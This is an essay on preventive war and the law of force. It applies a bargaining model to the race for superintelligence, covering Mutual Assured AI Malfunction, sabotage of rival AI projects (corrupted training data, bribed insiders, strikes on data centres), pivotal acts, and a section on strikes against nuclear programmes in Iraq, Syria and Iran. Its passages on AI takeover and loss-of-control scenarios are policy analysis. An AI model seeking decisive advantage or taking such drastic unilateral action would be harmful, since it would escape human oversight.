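Fighting now gives the declining state 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 on average. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state has to offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the declining state attacks.

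Both states could do better than war, which leaves the rising state with 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the rising state gave up all of the first prize and promised 0.4 of the second, it would get 0.6 and the declining state would get 1.4. But by the second period the declining state would accept 0.2, so the rising state would have no reason to give more. The declining state can foresee this, so it rejects the offer.

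Changing the numbers shows what drives the result.

| Later chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, at best | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Attack |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |

With a smaller shift in power, the states stay at peace, which is why Powell stressed large, fast shifts. Slightly greater losses from war make no difference, because they also weaken the declining state's threat to fight later and so reduce what it can expect from waiting. In this example, the losses must exceed 0.4 before the declining state prefers to wait.

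### What the target gets right

The declining state in the example gains from attacking only by stopping the other side from growing stronger. A target that accuses it of trying to keep others down is therefore right about its aim. The attack also harms the target, which can expect only 0.5 from war but would have had at least 0.8 if the declining state had waited. But the target would be wrong to conclude that the declining state must be acting out of hatred or a desire for more than it already has, since a state that wanted only to keep what it held would attack too.

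After a successful attack, the target faces the commitment problem because the attacker has kept its lead and cannot credibly promise never to exploit it. The target then has reason to look for protection that the attacker cannot take away, as Iraq did by some accounts after the Osirak raid.

The example assumes that both sides know how power will shift. Real leaders have to forecast it, and a wrong forecast could lead them to start an unnecessary war. The example also assumes that the rising state will use its new strength to demand more. Some states would not, but their current leaders cannot bind future ones, so the declining state has to consider what those future leaders might do.

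### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers on AI expect it to shift power faster than any weapon has. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggest that this state might find every hidden nuclear submarine or build a reliable missile defence, and so escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. They call the result a "strategic monopoly". The state would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

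"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that aims at an AI monopoly. It argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and the motive for it is strong.

The trigger is a bid for dominance, and the clearest sign of one is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. The paper imagines a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Rivals would have reason for alarm whether or not the developer kept control of its AI. If it did, it could dominate them, and if it didn't, the AI might endanger everyone.

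A state that wanted to stop such a project would begin with espionage, which would often require only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting training data or bribing insiders to tamper with the model. After that, it would move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on the data centre itself, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

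MAIM is meant to deter because a government that expects rivals to wreck its project before completion has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no government could escape the threat by building underground. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. In the two-period example's terms, MAIM tries to prevent the shift in power by means short of war.

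Several measures are supposed to keep the standoff stable. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty to stay vulnerable to each other. They would build the centres far from cities and improve their cyber weapons so that they relied less on missiles. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. The standoff is meant to be temporary, and the hope is that it would give states time and reason to agree on verification.

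### Objections to MAIM and a reply

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields advancing years before others. Intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other and might attack by mistake.

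Mazarr also doubts the threat, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. He thinks MAIM also rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order.

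In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered earlier versions of these objections. They say that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold, and that deterrence does not need exact thresholds anyway. For example, American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier warning thresholds.

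The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than suggested, because a blackout is public, while a company can hand its research over to AI gradually and in private. A foreign government would have to judge from outside whether research had become fully autonomous at a laboratory that still employed some human researchers.

One objection to MAIM is that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would cause escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They think MAIM makes a dangerous situation more orderly. This is a fair answer about the dangers that already exist, but MAIM also calls for states to expand their means of sabotage, which gives each of them more to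 fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. A government whose training run failed for ordinary reasons might therefore blame a rival.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that threatening to destroy a state's project might not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state fortified its project and also refused inspection and talks, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

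That inference repeats Dean Acheson's mistake about countries that felt threatened by NATO. A country that feared sabotage would also fortify its data centres, and it might turn away inspectors who could learn where to strike.

The two sides also disagree about who is the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercion comes from the bid for total dominance. They compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear efforts, though most of what they describe is prevention rather than pre-emption. A government in the lead would call its own project protective too, and would see the saboteur as trying to dominate.

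### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They reached the same conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

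Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in the RAND report's framework: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The first three have counterparts in the two-period example. The fourth matters because a leader who expects to fight sooner or later has less to lose by fighting now. The danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a lasting lead for the first mover. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, those behind have time to catch up and less reason to strike.

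A state with a monopoly on AGI could say that it was keeping a dangerous technology out of irresponsible hands, and might believe it. But it would also have a large lead to lose and perhaps better means of attack than anyone else. In the two-period example, a state in that position has a strong reason to strike, so its rivals would be right to fear it even if it were sincere.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify an attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling in small nuclear devices the way traffickers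 smuggle drugs. Nuclear weapons make North Korea fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy, and Fearon sees no reason why a richer and cleverer enemy would change that. In the example, nuclear retaliation would raise the cost of war far above 0.4.

His argument implies that nuclear powers are safe from conquest. It applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons, against which he expects AI to make armies more effective. Nor does it rule out small-scale sabotage. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that great-power wars are the easiest to deter because the losses they would bring are obvious, while limited or deniable attacks seem likely to bring smaller losses and less risk. An untraceable cyberattack is especially hard to deter by threatening punishment.

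Mueller adds that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants imagined China reaching AGI before any American firm. Their beliefs about the size and duration of the first mover's advantage influenced how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but endanger stability. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to follow American AI closely. It also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A Chinese government that shared that doubt would see less reason to sabotage an American project.

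This puts people who warn about AI in an awkward position. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, says that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, though he does not think that withholding this from them is an easy choice either. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but concedes that the US government has little say over how AI is described, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment.

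### Racing, restraint and riding it out

If fear of a rival's lead can provoke an attack, a country that races for the lead may provoke one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this case against an American race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, it accepts the race supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival and might judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was worth the risk.

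The United States could avoid this danger, they argue, only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or China might believe it had a good chance of winning, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage makes matters worse for the leader, because rivals will keep up if they can steal its research and will have more reason to use force if they cannot.

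Katzke and Futerman cite an example of alarming language from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and wrote of a possible "eternal 1991", an allusion to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He offered this as a way to protect democracy, but a planner in Moscow or Beijing would read it as a proposal for their own country's permanent military inferiority, and could be alarmed even if they believed he was sincere.

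Katzke and Futerman propose mutual restraint instead. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which, as in Kydd's game, restraint pays off only if the other side is likely enough to hold back too. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two values, but their text requires this order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

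That threshold rises to about 58% if the payoff for holding back while a rival races is −10 instead of 0. Supporters of a race, whose assumptions the paper adopts, think that falling behind would put a country at its enemy's mercy, so they would set this payoff low. In another of the paper's examples, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one with equally disastrous results. If the government cares only about survival, it will go ahead.

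Arms control is rare mainly because inspections open enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the inspected state, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman cite. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to police than most military technology, since training it would take enormous, visible data centres that serve few other purposes. They acknowledge that this advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

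RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a course that relies less on a rival's cooperation in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to knock out and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They present Rideout as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. It does not aim to win the race and would not slow anyone down. Mazarr's proposal is similar but adds formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that pledges alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries.

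Spare data centres and better backups threaten nobody, so they are closer to Jervis's example of bars on the windows than to his example of a navy. Countermeasures against an adversary's forces are more ambiguous, because an attacker would want them too. Rideout also conflicts with MAIM over fortification. Frelinger and Mueller think a well-protected AI industry promotes stability because attacking it would achieve little. Under MAIM, rivals could take the same protection as a sign that its owner was preparing to dominate them, and the protection would weaken their only means of stopping the owner. A country that wanted to reassure its rivals would therefore need to know which theory they held.

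### The pivotal act

Private developers face the same problem if they plan to use powerful AI to stop others from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "pivotal act" for a single step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. He uses it to show how much power the step would take and does not recommend it.

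Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that a laboratory's intention to shut down all others by force does harm long before the laboratory can act on it. The intention gives the other laboratories and their governments reason to treat it as a threat. They may race harder, cooperate less on safety or move against it first. Critch would rather have many institutions bring about a safe outcome together, through persuasion and regulation, than have one group impose it.

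The two-period example supports this objection. A rival that expected a pivotal act would expect to be unable to resist afterwards, and so to get nothing in the second period. It would then gain by fighting now if its chance of winning were above 55%, compared with 65% in the original example. Both figures assume that the planner gives up the entire first-period prize to keep the peace. If it offered only half, the 55% threshold would fall to 30%.

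Yudkowsky answers that gentler methods fail. A careful developer that builds a safe AI and does nothing more with it leaves a careless one free to build an unsafe AI soon afterwards. If that second AI would kill everyone, the careful developer's good relations with its competitors would not help. His colleague Nate Soares argued in 2022 that even a visible AI disaster might not move governments to act, since the COVID-19 pandemic had not led them to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

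Much of this dispute depends on whether others would stop without force. A plan for a pivotal act creates enemies needlessly if they would. If they would not, and the danger is as great as Yudkowsky thinks, the act would save the rivals along with everyone else. But the rivals would see it as a rescue only if they shared his forecast. They would also have to trust the planner to go no further, even though an AI able to disable every competitor could do much more and the planner could not credibly promise to leave that power unused. Secrecy would avoid the early hostility, but rivals who uncovered a hidden plan would have even more reason to fear it.

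In a 2023 article that Katzke and Futerman quote, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose member states would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes this kind of force from a pre-emptive strike because it punishes the breach of a clear standard, whereas pre-emptive strikes are dangerous partly because no such standard exists. A known rule does tell a target what to avoid, but Yudkowsky's version would also apply to countries outside the agreement. They could object, as Guyana did over Osirak, that nobody had given the members a veto over their projects.

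## Strikes on nuclear programmes and the test of necessity

A government that bombs a rival's nuclear plant usually fears what the rival could do once armed, and the two-period example shows that this fear can be rational. International lawyers give the fear little weight by itself. Under the test of necessity, they ask whether the government had to use force when it did because it had no other way to stop an attack.

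The classic wording of the necessity test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned it. Britain called the raid self-defence. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force had done nothing excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this standard the next year and argued that the raid had met it, but the two governments did not agree on that point.

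The UN Charter of 1945 looks stricter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council and bears the burden of justifying its use of force, as D'Alessandra notes in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026).

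Lawyers disagree about how much of Webster's rule survived the Charter. On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state must wait until an attack has begun. A middle view is that the word "inherent" preserved the older right, so a state may strike first at an imminent attack (pre-emptive action). The most permissive view would also allow force against a distant threat (preventive action). The US government moved towards that view in its 2002 national security strategy, months before it invaded Iraq, but few other governments have endorsed it.

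Much of the recent argument is about the word "imminent". Some lawyers consider an attack imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack may be a long way off. Israel appears to have relied on this idea to justify striking Iran. A broad version of the idea removes the distinction between pre-emption and prevention, since a state can nearly always say that a strike will be harder next year.

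### The High-level Panel's five criteria

In September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned the General Assembly about states that claimed a right to act without waiting for the Security Council. He called their logic a "fundamental challenge" to the principles on which world peace had rested since 1945. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, quotes the speech in *When is it right to fight?* and says Annan then appointed him to a new High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change.

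*A more secure world* (2004), the report of a United Nations panel, accepted that a threatened state may act alone if an attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. If the danger is real but not imminent, as when a hostile state tries to acquire nuclear weapons, the panel wanted the threatened state to take its arguments and evidence to the Security Council. The Council may authorise force against a distant threat, and the panel thought the Council might need to act earlier than it had in the past. The panel objected to states taking preventive action alone, but not to prevention in principle.

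Because a lawful war can still be unwise or wrong, the panel also proposed five criteria of legitimacy:

- Seriousness of threat: is the danger clear and grave enough to justify force?
- Proper purpose: is the main purpose to stop that danger, whatever other motives are present?
- Last resort: are there reasonable grounds to believe that every non-military option would fail?
- Proportional means: are the scale, duration and intensity of the action the minimum needed?
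- Balance of consequences: is the action likely to work, and unlikely to leave things worse than inaction would?

The second criterion is worded so that a state can still pass if it also gains power from a strike, which matters in disputes over motive. The Strategist's *When may states use force?* describes the five criteria as very widely accepted. Governments do argue in these terms, but at the 2005 UN summit they declined to adopt the criteria as guidelines for the Security Council.

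### The case for acting earlier, and the reply

A nuclear threat may not look imminent in Webster's sense until it is too late. Engineers enrich uranium and shape it into a weapon indoors, and a missile can deliver it within minutes of a decision to use it. The panel set out another argument for a looser rule, which is that acting early may do less harm, for instance by destroying a reactor before it can release fallout. Israel had used that argument over Osirak.

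The panel answered that if a threat is not imminent and the Council refuses to authorise force, there is "by definition" time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later. This doesn't quite follow, because the chance to use force effectively may pass before the threat becomes imminent. Suppose a state needs two years to build a bomb but will finish moving its equipment under a mountain, where no bomber can reach it, in six months. If the Council refuses at the end of the fifth month, nineteen months remain for diplomacy but only one for a strike. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, made this argument about Iran in 2012, when he warned of a "zone of immunity".

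Advocates of a looser rule also distrust the Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision. The panel conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, and proposed to reform it from within. A critique published by the Hoover Institution dismissed this approach as idealism that ignored the incentives states respond to. More than twenty years later, the same five members still have vetoes, and a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to wait for reform.

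The panel's better reply was that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." To justify a strike, Iran could cite the nuclear arsenal that Israel is widely believed to have, and India and Pakistan could each cite the other's. A supporter of the looser rule might limit it to threats from states that have openly called for another's destruction, an argument Israel's defenders make about Iran. But each government would still judge for itself how serious the words were, and most rivals have made statements the other side could quote.

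### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel carried out the first two of these attacks alone and the later two together with the United States.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Unnamed Israeli sources; inspectors satisfied | Secret at the time; inspectors later judged a reactor very likely | Highly enriched uranium and a formal finding of non-compliance; no proof of a decision to build a bomb | Conflicting US statements about a programme already set back |
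| Alternatives tried | Pressure on France, the supplier | No public effort | US–Iran talks, still under way | US–Iran talks, still under way |
| Scale | One raid on one site | One raid on one building | Twelve days of attacks | A war still unsettled in November |
| Stated aim | To prevent an Iraqi bomb | None until 2018 | To end the nuclear threat, and for Israel the missile threat too | Nuclear programme, missiles, militias and, at times, the regime |
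| Reaction | Unanimous condemnation in the Security Council | Near silence | Division, and no Council resolution | Condemnation by most lawyers; excuses or support from many Western governments |

### Osirak and its effect on Iraq

The UN Security Council condemned the 1981 raid and described it as a serious threat to the whole inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It noted the agency's testimony that Iraq's safeguards had worked satisfactorily, and it considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel "urgently" to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

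But Resolution 487 carried no penalty. According to Assembly for Peace's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024), the UN General Assembly noted in November that Israel had not complied, called on all states to stop arming it and asked the Council to enforce compliance. The Assembly's resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. The United States had joined the condemnation in June but voted against this resolution, which also criticised US arms supplies to Israel. Israel has never opened its Dimona reactor to the agency's inspectors.

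The raid meets the requirement of proportional means well, since it lasted minutes, hit one site and killed about eleven people. The case that it was a last resort is weaker. Israel had pressed France for years over the reactor, but it did not ask the Council or the IAEA to test its evidence before bombing.

Scholars still argue about the raid's overall effect. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used several new Iraqi sources to trace the history of the nuclear programme and found that the effects were mixed. The raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed before. But the loss of the reactor also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, which was slower and more difficult. The weapons programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

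The opposing view is that Israel's strike on the reactor held back Iraq's nuclear programme for ten crucial years. When Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had no nuclear weapon to deter the coalition that drove it out. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, later gave the Israeli air force's former commander a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the American task easier.

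The two assessments differ over what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. If Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, as Braut-Hegghammer found, Israel did not delay one. But a government can want a bomb before it organises a programme to build it, and an intact reactor would have given Saddam Hussein an easier start if he had later ordered such a programme. The raid alone does not explain why Iraq had no bomb after 1990, because Iraq lost a war that it had started for other reasons, and inspectors then dismantled what they found. Their discoveries partly vindicated Israel's distrust of inspections, since Iraq had run a large secret programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites. They also supported the Council's fear for the inspection system, because the programme that the IAEA had missed followed the raid.

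### Syria and the advantages of silence

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Israel said nothing publicly, while Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace but denied that the building had any nuclear purpose. In April 2008 US intelligence officials released photographs from inside the building and described it as a reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing the building before inspectors could examine it and the United States for withholding its information. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

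Israel therefore had better evidence than in 1981, though it had done less to try other means. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused because US intelligence agencies were confident about the reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He preferred to expose the site and apply diplomatic pressure.

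Hardly any government except North Korea's condemned the raid. Israel had not claimed a right to strike, so other governments did not have to accept or reject one, and Syria could not demand redress for a reactor it denied ever having. Syria's poor relations with its neighbours and with Western governments probably also discouraged criticism.

Few preventive actors could copy Israel's silence about its 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. Silence suits a single overnight raid, but it can't work for a long campaign or for a measure meant to warn others. Israel ended its silence in March 2018, when it admitted the attack and its leaders presented it as a message to their remaining enemies.

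### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. The public evidence of danger was stronger than in either earlier case. Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usual in weapons, and on 12 June the IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. But nobody had shown that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

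The case for the attack was weakest on the requirement of last resort. American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting since April and had scheduled another round for 15 June. The Philippine broadcaster GMA Network reported that the talks ended with the attacks. Iran kept enriching uranium during the talks, which defenders of the strikes could cite, but an agreement to stop was one of the subjects under discussion.

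Israel also had the argument that it was already defending itself in a continuing war, because Iran had been so deeply involved in its allied militias' attacks on Israel since 7 October 2023. A state in that position can strike its enemy's weapons programmes without showing that a new attack is about to begin, though the force must still be necessary and proportionate. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) accepts this argument for the June 2025 attack, although it finds that no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. The argument depends on holding Iran responsible for what the militias did, and most of the international lawyers who responded to the June attack were very critical of it.

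### Iran from 28 February 2026

The strikes of 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the case for urgency was weaker by the following February. D'Alessandra points out that President Donald Trump's renewed talk of a nuclear threat contradicted both his own claim that the earlier bombing had "obliterated" the programme and the assessments of the IAEA and US intelligence. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Iran was rebuilding at new sites that bombs could not reach. His claim repeated Barak's argument and was hard for outsiders to check. Negotiations were in progress, as they had been in 2025, and GMA Network describes that February's round in Geneva as the "most serious" of the year's talks.

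American officials made several self-defence arguments. Trump said Iran was going to attack first, but the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, treated 47 years of Iranian hostility and support for terrorism as one long series of attacks. Trump had also warned of missiles that could "soon" reach the United States, but his director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran "could begin to develop" such missiles before 2035.

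Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason. He said Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then have hit American forces, so the United States moved first. By that account the danger was imminent, but an ally's decision had created it, and Washington could have tried to change that decision. Rubio later retracted the statement. D'Alessandra doubts it because the State Department did not tell Americans to leave the fourteen countries affected by Iran's retaliation until four days after the strikes began. Secrecy or bad planning could also explain the delay, and she herself links it to staff cuts at the department.

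The aims widened beyond weapons. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to "take over your government". International law does not permit a war for regime change. D'Alessandra doubts that regime change was Washington's main aim, because US forces had hit mainly military targets and Trump had said he might work with someone from inside the regime. Israeli leaders vowed to fight until the regime collapsed, but later softened that position.

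If D'Alessandra is right, the United States could still argue that it passed the panel's test of proper purpose, which concerns only the main aim. The test of proportional means is harder to satisfy. The minimum force needed depends on the threat, so every further threat that officials cited made a larger war seem necessary. By late March the fighting had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region.

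### Why many governments excused the war

Most international lawyers who commented on the 2026 attack called it unlawful. Even Michael Schmitt, an American specialist who had been open to a self-defence argument for Israel in June 2025, wrote with two colleagues just before the attack that no similar justification existed. Many Western governments responded mildly or with approval. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) collects their first statements. The prime ministers of Canada and Australia, in nearly the same words, supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, and they neither defended nor condemned the strikes.

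Spain was the first European Union country to condemn the war clearly, and Italy later joined it in rejecting the war's legality. France also criticised the war's legality but blamed Iran for the escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

One explanation is that these governments thought the war illegal but legitimate. The phrase comes from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which was meant to stop violence by Serbian forces against the Albanian majority in Kosovo. NATO had no mandate from the Security Council, where Russia would have used its veto. Russia's draft resolution to stop the bombing failed by 12 votes to 3. In 2000 an independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded that the campaign was illegal but legitimate, because diplomatic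 options had run out and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, came close to this position in 2026 when he acknowledged that the operation broke the rules but called it "justified for global security". Yet the commission's reasons fit Iran badly. Diplomacy had not been exhausted. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January, but the killing had peaked a month before the strikes, and D'Alessandra notes that Washington had soon shifted from concern for the protesters to demands about the nuclear programme. Kosovo is also a poor precedent for the nuclear argument, because NATO was responding to violence that outsiders could observe, not to a forecast.

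A more general objection to the formula is that any government can use it. Russia justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly with a baseless claim that Ukraine was committing genocide against ethnic Russians. A government that excuses an unlawful war because the cause is just has to explain who decides which causes are just. In the case of Kosovo, the commission did not give its judgment until a year after the bombing.

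Another explanation is self-preservation. Nineteenth-century jurists held that a state's first duty was to survive, and that this duty could override its ordinary legal obligations. Most lawyers think the UN Charter ended that doctrine. Just Security's *Crossroads* essay suggests it has survived implicitly, and presents Israel as a state whose enemy has worked for decades to destroy it while the Security Council did nothing effective. The essay still calls a revival of the doctrine highly problematic, because any state could abuse it.

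This account overstates the Council's inaction. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in several resolutions between 2006 and 2010 and endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, five months before the war, although Russia and China rejected the move. Self-preservation may describe how Israelis saw the danger, but it explains less about Canada or Australia, whose survival Iran did not threaten. Iran's leaders could use the doctrine too, and after a war that killed their head of state, they have a stronger claim that their survival requires a bomb.

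The *Crossroads* essay gives more weight to Iran's own conduct. It argues that the regime lost its standing as a legitimate member of international society when it massacred protesters and then fired missiles at neighbouring states. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, spoke of the regime's "murderous nature" when he said that international law was not the only framework for judging the attack. Britain's response to the American strikes of June 2025 offers a rough check on this explanation. Britain called Iran's programme a serious threat, noted that British forces had not taken part and did not say whether the strikes were lawful. It took almost the same position eight months later. The massacre in January 2026 therefore can't account for Britain's reticence, though it may have made outright support easier for others.

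Alliance pressure fits that continuity better. In the week the war began, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion. European governments depended on American arms and protection, and Trump had shown that he would punish critics. He threatened Spain with sanctions for its stance. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that this was not the moment to lecture allies, and that Germany shared many of their goals but could not achieve them itself. He could have said this because he agreed with the war or because he feared Washington, so the remark is weak evidence for either motive.

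The Osirak votes fit the same pattern. The Security Council condemned Israel unanimously in June 1981, when the United States was willing to join and no member risked anything by voting for the resolution. When a General Assembly resolution proposed cutting off arms to Israel and criticised the United States, 34 countries abstained. They may have abstained because the text was stronger, without any American pressure, but many governments evidently find it easier to defend a rule when the United States is on their side.

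Few of the governments that excused the 2026 war called it lawful. That matters because a customary rule of international law changes when states act in a new way and also claim a right to do so. The United States and Israel did argue that the war was lawful, but mostly by stretching familiar ideas such as a continuing attack, and they did not ask others to accept a general right of preventive war. The rule against preventive war therefore remains in place, though a future attacker will have noticed that the states that broke it faced few consequences.

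### The war after the April ceasefire

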